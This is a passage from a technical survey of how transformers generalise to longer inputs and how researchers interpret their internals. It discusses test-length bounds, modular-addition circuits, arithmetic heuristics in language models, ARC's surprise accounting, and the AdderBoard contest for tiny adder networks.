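The proof depends on counts that can grow without limit. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits, and Yang and colleagues show that this rounding can make the bound computable again. Their negative result covers transformers that round everywhere except inside attention. If attention rounds too, the transformer can count only up to some threshold, and testing up to a length exponential in the size of the program is enough.

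In the worst case, a test can't be much shorter. A program that answers yes only when the input is exactly 1,000,000 a's can be very short, because that number takes only 20 binary digits. No shorter input distinguishes it from a program that always answers no. Limited counting also prevents such a transformer from deciding, at every length, whether an input contains more a's than b's.

| Kind of rule | Measure of size | Test length that is enough |
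|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, depth one | Largest number in the program, T | Proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, depth two, without fixed offsets | T and the number of attention heads | T to a power that grows with the number of heads |
| C-RASP, depth two or more | Size of the program | No computable bound |
| Positive C-RASP (equivalent to transformers that also round inside attention) | Size of the program | Exponential in the size |

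Even at a modest length, there are far too many inputs to test them all. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer are needed for the last kind of rule in the table. If two such programs differ, they differ on some string that can be described briefly using repeated blocks, such as "a 500,000 times, then b, then ab 300 times". This cuts the number of strings needed from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. It also suggests testing long, repetitive inputs, which random sampling almost never produces.

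Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. The task is to decide whether an input contains an even number of a's and no more than 50 of them. A C-RASP program can list the permitted numbers, 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the theory predicts that transformers will length-generalise, but in experiments they don't. The list grows with the maximum, and the bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with the maximum. Checking only for more than 50 a's needs a much smaller program, and transformers length-generalised much better on tasks of that kind. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound doesn't show that learning needs so many examples.

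*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) obtains bounds for transformers with one or two layers by replacing long inputs with short ones. The proof compares two networks. For any long input, it constructs a short one that has nearly the same effect on each network, for instance by keeping the symbols that receive attention in nearly the same proportions. If the two networks nearly agree on all short inputs, they must also nearly agree on the long one.

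The bound for one layer with limited precision includes the term 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. When p = 16, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.5 raises this term from about 65,000 symbols to about 4.3 billion.

Most of these bounds assume that the learner sees every input up to the required length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) allows for a random sample. It constructs a machine that detects any difference between a fixed-precision transformer and the correct rule. The machine never returns to a state it has left, so if its longest chain of states has C steps, a transformer that matches the rule on all inputs up to length C also matches it on inputs of every length.

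However, random inputs of length C may hardly ever go through the whole chain. With two symbols and C = 20, the chance that one does can be as low as one in a million. At length 40, the chance is at least 56%, so doubling the length cuts the number of examples in the bound by a factor of about 590,000. In experiments at five times the training length, longer training strings could also greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

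Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic figures for actual networks. The guarantee is also an average over random inputs, so a network could meet it and still fail on a rare kind of input, just as an adder can fail on long carries.

### Learners that never read their position

He and Wu look at which information a learner uses to choose its next action. They compare two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol under its position and looks up the positions in reverse order. The other adds one to a counter for each symbol it receives and subtracts one for each symbol it writes. It chooses its answer by looking up what it recorded the last time the counter had its current value.

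The counter's value grows with the input, but the second learner uses only whether two values match. In the terminology of He and Wu, a quantity such as position is a "coordinate", because it takes new values as inputs get longer. They call a match a "coincidence", which has the same two possible values, yes and no, at every length.

A learner that reads a coordinate while it answers has a twin, which is He and Wu's name for the rival described in the first section. The twin is a copy of the learner that answers differently only for values of the coordinate that never occurred in training.

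A finite test can close this gap for the second learner. If the string contains only 0s and 1s, there are just eight possible situations: the learner is either receiving or answering, the incoming symbol is 0 or 1, and the symbol it finds in memory is 0 or 1. All eight occur in strings of length 2 or less, so a learner that takes the same steps as the algorithm on those strings will do so at every length its memory can hold.

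This requires agreement on the inner steps, including how the counter moves, as well as on the answers. If a tester sees only the answers, a wrong rule with spare internal states can still pass on short inputs. He and Wu prove that, for a controller of limited size, some finite test length excludes all such rules, because there are finitely many of them and each fails on some input. But with unlimited memory, these learners can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do while reading one symbol per step. No program can decide for every pair of such machines whether they always agree, so no general method can calculate the required test length.

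The memory built into He and Wu's model consists of rings that turn together when the controller moves them. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions return to the same combination after 2,310 steps. He and Wu trained the controller, LSTMs and transformers on Delétang and colleagues' 15 tasks from the previous section, again with up to 40 symbols in training and 41 to 500 in the test.

| Network | Runs that learned the training lengths | Of these, runs averaging at least 99% on longer inputs |
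|---|---|---|
| Controller with built-in memory | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |

All 12 successful LSTM runs were on tasks that a finite-state machine can do. The system with built-in memory also solved reversal, duplication and binary addition, but it didn't learn five of the tasks, including multiplication, even at the training lengths. The comparison is uneven because He and Wu gave that system the kind of memory their theory calls for.

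They trained on five symbols, then swapped in larger rings with over a million combinations for the million-symbol reversal mentioned in the first section. The controller needed no retraining because it never reads the rings' positions.

Training on very short inputs still did not ensure that the system learned addition. All possible situations in binary addition occur by a length of nine symbols. Yet when trained on inputs of up to ten symbols, the system learned a rule that, much like quus, matched addition in training but differed from it on longer sums. After training on inputs of up to 20 symbols, it added at least 99.2% of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly.

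He and Wu also test for a coordinate without using long inputs. They gave some controllers the number of the current step during training, then shifted that number by up to 460 in the test. On reversal, at most 0.05% of answers changed, and the controllers still made no errors at length 500. On modular arithmetic, 33–55% of answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 was 29–67%. A network with access to its position may therefore learn to ignore it, and this test can show whether it has.

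### What a single pass cannot do

A transformer of fixed depth cannot do some tasks, however well it learns. Suppose the input is a list of shuffles of five objects, and the answer is the objects' final order. A network could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, but the network has the same number of layers for both. Parity is easier in this respect, because a network can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is even, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for shuffles.

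TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the circuits may grow wider with the input and their parts can count. A standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*). Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that combining shuffles of five objects and evaluating nested true-or-false formulas both lie outside TC⁰. Zhou and colleagues give a limit that doesn't depend on this belief. A transformer's work grows roughly with the square of the input length, so no transformer can do a task that requires work growing with the cube.

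A transformer can overcome the limits of its fixed depth by looping, as described earlier, or by writing out intermediate steps. When it writes out steps, it makes another pass for each symbol and can use everything it has written so far. With enough steps, a transformer with suitable weights can simulate any Turing machine.

Weights that solve a problem may exist even if a network can't learn them from short examples. Kraus and colleagues prove that a network that writes out its steps can solve only problems in TC⁰ if those steps use a fixed set of symbols and follow a C-RASP program, even one with position codes. The guarantee for the idealised learner therefore doesn't extend to problems outside TC⁰, even when the network writes out its steps.

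The paper identifies copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of many entries about the same item as two obstacles. It overcomes the first by giving every place in the input its own label, and the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and can hold 0 or 1. If the record contains one more change from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1. The network can find the cell's value by counting changes, without locating the latest entry.

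With an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can provably learn to imitate any Turing machine at all lengths. Real networks have a finite vocabulary, so they eventually run out of labels. The proof also helps explain why column labels made longer sums easier in earlier experiments.

Kraus and colleagues then trained small transformers on inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to 60. On parity, recording changes worked well up to twice the training length, while ordinary written steps failed. On shuffles of five objects, labels helped up to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining labels with recorded changes worked best. These results come from the three best seeds, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what the formats make possible but not how often training succeeds.

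### From ideal learners to trained networks

The ideal learners in these theorems can search through all the candidate rules and find one that fits every example. Real training changes the weights a little at a time and uses only a sample of the possible inputs. Yang and colleagues argue that if length generalisation is hard for an ideal learner, it must be even harder for a real one.

This argument is convincing for a guarantee that has to cover every C-RASP program, but it doesn't show that training will fail on a particular task. A real network's inductive bias may favour ordinary rules over the unusual alternatives in the proof. In experiments, transformers often handle inputs a few times longer than those they were trained on.

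The positive theorems don't guarantee perfect networks either. Zhou and colleagues neither expected nor observed perfect accuracy at arbitrary lengths, and they suggest noisy training and limited precision as causes. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy eventually falls even in networks with enough layers and precision to express the right rule. They suggest that the training inputs may have been too short to rule out every rival rule. Their theorem allows this explanation, but only experiments can distinguish it from imperfect training.

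If researchers can work out from a trained network's weights which rule it follows, they can try to prove that rule correct directly, without using tests to exclude every rival rule.

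## Looking inside the network

Researchers can inspect a trained network by recording the activity of its units while it runs and checking what information that activity contains. They can also work out what the weights compute, then change parts of the network and see whether its answers change as expected.

### Reading intermediate states

Sorting is a good task for the first kind of inspection, because insertion sort, merge sort and other procedures reach the same sorted list through different intermediate stages. For example, halfway through its insertions, insertion sort has sorted the first half of the list and has not touched the rest.

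*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) examines a standard network from the CLRS benchmark, which supplies the inputs, answers and intermediate steps of known algorithms. The network has one node for each number in the list and updates all the nodes at every step. It is trained to predict both the final order and the "hints", which describe each stage of insertion sort by giving, for example, the current order of the numbers.

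During training, the error on the final order fell quickly, but the error on the hints stayed high. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then took the part of the network that turns the last state into an answer and applied it to earlier states, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. The answers were fully sorted for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. The real procedure, which inserts one number per step in this benchmark, finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and 59 at step 15.

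The network was therefore not following insertion sort closely, although its training included every stage of the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this shortcut learning. They caution that an early sorted list doesn't show which procedure the network uses, because the output part normally runs only at the end.

"Shortcut" may be the wrong word. Each node receives messages from all the others, so it could count how many numbers are smaller than its own, which immediately gives its place in the sorted list. That is a correct algorithm for lists of any length. The experiment used only lists of 16 numbers, so it can't distinguish this algorithm from a rule that fails on lists of other lengths.

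Mylonas and Spyropoulos then designed a network that has to work more like insertion sort. The numbers sit in a chain, and only neighbours can swap. Each place in the chain has one of six roles, such as "holds the number being inserted". After every step, the network rounds its activity to one of these roles, so only the roles and the numbers carry forward. The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours. A shared node collects information from the whole chain, because information from neighbours isn't enough for a distant place to detect when an insertion has finished.

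After training on lists of 16 numbers, the new network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers and got all the roles right along the way. A random list of 128 numbers needs about 4,064 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16. This success depended on training the shared node to signal the end of each insertion. Without that supervision, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it still had all the information it needed and was trained on the correct roles and numbers. The result is good evidence that the network carries out insertion sort, but little evidence about whether training could discover the procedure.

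More generally, reading a network's states can't show whether the information found there affects its answer. In the networks that Morrison and colleagues trained to compute 2x + 2, a simple readout found both 2x and x + 1 in every layer. Researchers have to intervene to find out which information a network uses.

### How a small transformer adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

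The network's method resembles reading a clock, where a full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the remainder needs no separate calculation. Each hour on a clock face is 30°. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which points in the same direction as 30°, so the meeting ends at 1.

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, going from one number to the next means turning by k/113 of a full circle. If w stands for that angle, the calculation has four steps:

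1. The network turns each input number into a point on the circle. The number a becomes the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention mechanism and the next layer multiply and combine these coordinates to get the point for the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compare the point for c with the point for the sum:

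   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up the results from all the circles and chooses the c with the highest total.

With a single circle, the right answer would score barely higher than the best wrong answer. On the circle with k = 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, the answer that is too high by 8 scores 1.4, and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

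Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network and measuring its loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activity of these units with the formulas left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the signals that carry the five frequencies from the middle layer to the output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

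These checks are much stronger than finding sines and cosines in the network's activity, because the account correctly predicts which changes are harmful.

Inspection also revealed progress that wasn't visible in the test score. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the score on the hidden pairs hardly changed, but the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the circular method. The score jumped only after that, while weight decay was removing the remaining memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies of the finished network to measure this progress, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

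### Different circuits, same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. They call the first method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. For every answer, all the pairs that produce it have their midpoints on one such line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Opposite directions along a line mean the same answer, so the method needs absolute values, which a network's units can calculate more easily than products.

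The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores that the two methods give to an answer c reflect this:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

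The extra factor also helps tell the methods apart, because it should make the score of the right answer depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. When they kept one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. A standard transformer behaved like a Clock. When they varied the strength of attention between these two designs, networks switched methods at a fairly sharp boundary.

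Most of the successful networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right had arranged the numbers in circles. Among transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. Others had arranged the numbers in lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later analysis.

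Sometimes a network looks disordered only because researchers are using the wrong tool. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a simple pattern by ordering the numbers as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, and it does this addition on circles.

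How many algorithms these networks have learned also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm lies behind the different circuits for modular addition. The Clock and the Pizza both add up scores from several circles, but they differ in how they combine the two numbers on each circle.

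### Rules of thumb in language models

Each network discussed so far did only one small task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic. In the problems for Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, all the numbers were between 0 and 1,000, and the model reads each as a single symbol. With problems this small, the model might be using a lookup table.

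Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model that contribute to its answers to arithmetic problems. They gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part with the activity the same part had shown for 21 + 17. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the part contributed to the answer. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally got right. The model needed only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

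Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as whether the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many units each raise the score of 158 a little, until it has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of pattern.

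They then switched off all units of one type at a time. On problems with the matching pattern, this reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because each problem matches several patterns. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This also happened in versions of the model saved earlier in training, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

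In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, slightly more units matched the problems the model got wrong, but the units' total support for the right answer was a little lower in those problems. The errors therefore seem to come from weak rules rather than missing ones, though the difference in support was small.

A collection of rough rules can still give an exact answer. If one rule narrows the answer to between 150 and 165 and another to numbers ending in 8, the answer must be 158. But rules tied to particular ranges don't work for numbers outside those ranges, whereas the column method does. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of pattern themselves, and that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

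### Heuristics or a circuit?

Some later work supports this picture. According to *The Lookahead Limitation*, language models struggle to add several numbers because they use a simple rule that estimates the carry by looking only one column ahead. All the models tested had this limitation, regardless of how they split numbers into symbols.

Other studies have found more orderly mechanisms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models have separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds of an answer, and that intervening on a group changes the corresponding digit. The paper concludes that the models use structured processes and not just heuristics. The column method also handles digits separately, but if the groups produce their digits independently, each group has to compute the carry it needs.

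*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them with a form of the Clock. Researchers have also described GPT-J, the model the paper examines in detail, as a bag of heuristics.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for different tasks. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle of 12 and could answer by moving round that circle.

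To establish this, Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal result from one problem to another. When they inserted the result from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The transfer also worked in reverse. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February".

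This also explained some of the model's mistakes. It often gave the wrong answer to questions such as which month comes 20 months after October. But in 63% of the transfers from such questions, the model produced the right sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the units there. Groups of these units track the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period 10, for instance, tracks the sum's last digit. The researchers could also change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by adjusting these signals. They had to make the signals about ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

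The same units can fit both descriptions. A unit that responds to every fifth sum looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with the other groups it can determine the whole sum. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit as several parallel computations that are individually ambiguous but agree on one answer. The model also uses the circuit for months and hours, so the circuit is more than a set of unrelated rules for arithmetic problems. But the numbers in these experiments went up to only about 100, so the results don't show that the model can add numbers of any length.

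The dispute is still open. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including heuristics, pattern matching on symbols, and two parallel pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact value.

Transformers can learn to represent a carry explicitly when the training encourages it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* examines a small network that multiplies four-digit numbers and writes a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network's activity encodes the carry into the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on large language models, because their training data never required them to handle carries systematically.

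### Can one network contain several algorithms?

The two descriptions of GPT-J raise the question of whether inspection can ever single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

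Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- They looked for parts of the network that could reproduce all its outputs alone, then tried to interpret each unit in those parts as a logical operation. They found many such parts, and each part had several valid interpretations.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate values when changed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and each matched it in several places.

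Sutter and colleagues' theorem, described in the first section, leads to a similar conclusion for large networks if the dictionary between network and algorithm can take any form. Méloux and colleagues found the problem in networks with only a few units.

They also consider giving up on a unique explanation and accepting any that lets researchers predict or control the network. Other options are to set stricter criteria or to require several kinds of evidence together. Geiger and colleagues come close to the first option in their reply to Sutter and colleagues, because they value an explanation for what it predicts about untried inputs.

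XOR is an extreme case for this reply, because it has only four inputs and all of them have been tried. Larger tasks offer more ways to compare explanations. The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answer to every sum, but their predicted output scores differ, so Zhong and colleagues could use those scores to tell them apart. Such a comparison can rule out a particular rival explanation, but not one that nobody has thought of.

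### From weights to programs and proofs

An explanation is easier to check if it takes the form of a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such programs for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method looks for internal states that it can translate into whole numbers or bits, records how each state and input lead to the next state, and searches for a short formula that fits the record. For a parity network, the formula would be that the new state is 1 if the old state and the incoming symbol differ. The method then writes the result as Python code. It found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks.

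People can read such a program and prove it correct for inputs of every length. The proof applies to the network only if the network keeps following the program. The translation into whole numbers can hide small errors, which could build up over a long input, as they did in the looped transformers described earlier.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then proved that its accuracy is at least a certain value. One proof runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes almost no work. Other proofs fall between these two, using knowledge of the weights to avoid checking every case. The better people understand the network, the shorter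 they can make the proof for a given guarantee. A wrong explanation can't produce a valid proof, so this is a strict test of whether an explanation is correct.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, supported this work but doubts that such proofs will be possible for large networks. Its main objection, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction inside the network, even those that hardly matter. These allowances add up, so shorter proofs give weaker guarantees.

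ARC proposes using estimates instead, which assume no further structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. ARC made such an estimate for the same small transformer, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimum values did. Unlike a valid proof, however, an estimate can be wrong because of structure nobody has noticed.

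### Counting what is left unexplained

ARC also proposes a way to measure how much an explanation explains, called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are in bits. The first counts the facts that the explanation relies on but does not account for. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is, given those facts.

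ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves of the circuit process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The AND, OR and NOT gates appear to be random, yet the circuit outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each of these outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

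The first clue is that the final gate is an OR. Describing this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate gives "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. The second clue is a regular relation between the NOT gates in the two halves, which takes another 15 bits to describe and helps very little on its own. The third clue, which takes 7 bits, is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This explains the output completely, because the two halves must then always give opposite results. For example, if one half computes "x and y", the other computes "not x or not y". One of these is always true, so the final OR gate always gives "true".

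| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The same measure applies to a network that may have memorised its answers. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of its behaviour if no other explanation has a lower total. The measure also helps with the non-uniqueness objection, because every free choice in a contrived dictionary adds to the explanation's surprise. But it can't distinguish between two equally simple explanations, such as the two ways of computing XOR.

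ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection training applied to find the network, also measured in bits. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing how close researchers can get to this standard. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

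| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only if the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits.

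The main practical advantage of estimates like ARC's is that they take far less computation than random testing. ARC's calculation took only a few operations, while random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to estimate such a low error rate.

ARC has worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units in the 432-parameter network do. Some of them track the largest number so far with one of the numbers left out. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. The lower maximum is the second-largest number, which the network has to find. Most of the other 11 units have many more strong connections. ARC has not found a way to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing can estimate it, and would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. Testing 10,000 random lists would give the accuracy to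 within about 0.4 percentage points.

Nanda and colleagues' network has about 226,000 parameters, over 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network, yet they could explain 95% of the variation in its output scores with five frequencies. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to understand. Modular addition has a regular solution that repeats the same calculation for each frequency, and researchers have not found a comparable pattern in most of the 432-parameter network. ARC also sets a stricter standard than Nanda and colleagues did, requiring an explanation to account for how often the network is wrong.

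## Could a hand-written program do as well?

A person who knows the rule for a task can calculate weights for a network without training it. This shows that a network of that design can express the rule, which helps explain why training succeeds or fails. They can also write an ordinary program, which shows how much work the task takes without a neural network. Comparing the trained network with that program shows whether the network is useful as a tool.

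### Calculating the weights by hand

Two units are enough for a yes-or-no decision, and many hand-set networks rely on this. Write relu(a) for the formula that turns a negative total into zero and leaves any other total unchanged. For whole numbers t and θ:

relu(t − θ + 1) − relu(t − θ) = 1 if t is at least θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 10, the two units detect a carry in the column method. A total of 12 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a total of 9 gives 0 − 0 = 0.

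If the network writes the lowest digit first, it can work out the carry from the column it has just finished. If that column contained the digits x and y, and the network wrote z, then x + y − z is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 if it did not. The same two units with θ = 9 therefore recover the carry. The network never needs the columns before that one, even in a long run of carries, because z already includes their effect.

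Hand-set networks can also add without using columns. The 36-parameter adder mentioned earlier holds the whole sum in a single number. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that attention builds this number by weighting each digit by a power of ten. The network then writes the answer from the highest digit down, each time choosing the largest digit that fits and subtracting its place value. For 372 + 158 = 530, it writes 5, which leaves 30, then 3, which leaves 0, and finally 0.

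This method gives correct answers to 10-digit sums, but it isn't an algorithm for addition at every length. 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, so longer sums lose their last digits. The network's maker doubts that training could find these weights, because the very large output scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains networks with 64-bit numbers.

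### The AdderBoard contest

Papailiopoulos's contest, AdderBoard, compares trained and hand-set weights on the same task. It began when he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other people then submitted smaller ones.

AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-set networks separately. Contestants may use any general-purpose training method and choose the number format, the network's design and the training examples. The network must use attention and write its answer one symbol at a time. The program that runs it must work unchanged if someone swaps in weights for a different task. Without this rule, the program could line up the digits and pass on the carries itself, and the network would only have to supply the 200-entry table for adding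 single columns.

| Network | Weights | Parameters | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude Code network | Trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| First Codex network | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Best trained entry, April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Best hand-set entry, April 2026 | Calculated | 10 | 100% |

The test is easier than the task, because an entry needs only 99% accuracy on random pairs. The shortcut that uses three columns to the right of each digit scores 99.7%, so it would qualify. The evidence is better for the entries with perfect scores, since they also passed the ten edge cases.

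Others have reported smaller networks. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that gets all 10,010 test sums right. Zarechnev lists Claude, a language model, as co-author. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a five-parameter network with the same score, which an AI agent designed for about four dollars. Ganesan gives the previous record as ten parameters under strict counting, or six under a disputed count.

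Zarechnev and Claude call the difference in parameter count between trained and hand-set networks the "discoverability gap", and attribute it to not knowing the solution in advance. They gave the counts as 57 for trained networks and about 40 for hand-set ones. By the April table, the hand-set count had already fallen to 10, while the trained count was still 57.

Neither figure is a fixed property of training. Early contestants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but others later trained a 311-parameter network that scored 99.999% and then a 62-parameter network that scored 100%. Zarechnev and Claude went from 242 parameters to 57 by repeatedly inspecting a trained network, finding weights that were unused or nearly equal, and building that pattern into the next design. Some of these changes had ruined larger networks and worked only in smaller ones. Failing to train a network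 of a given size is therefore weak evidence that it can't be done.

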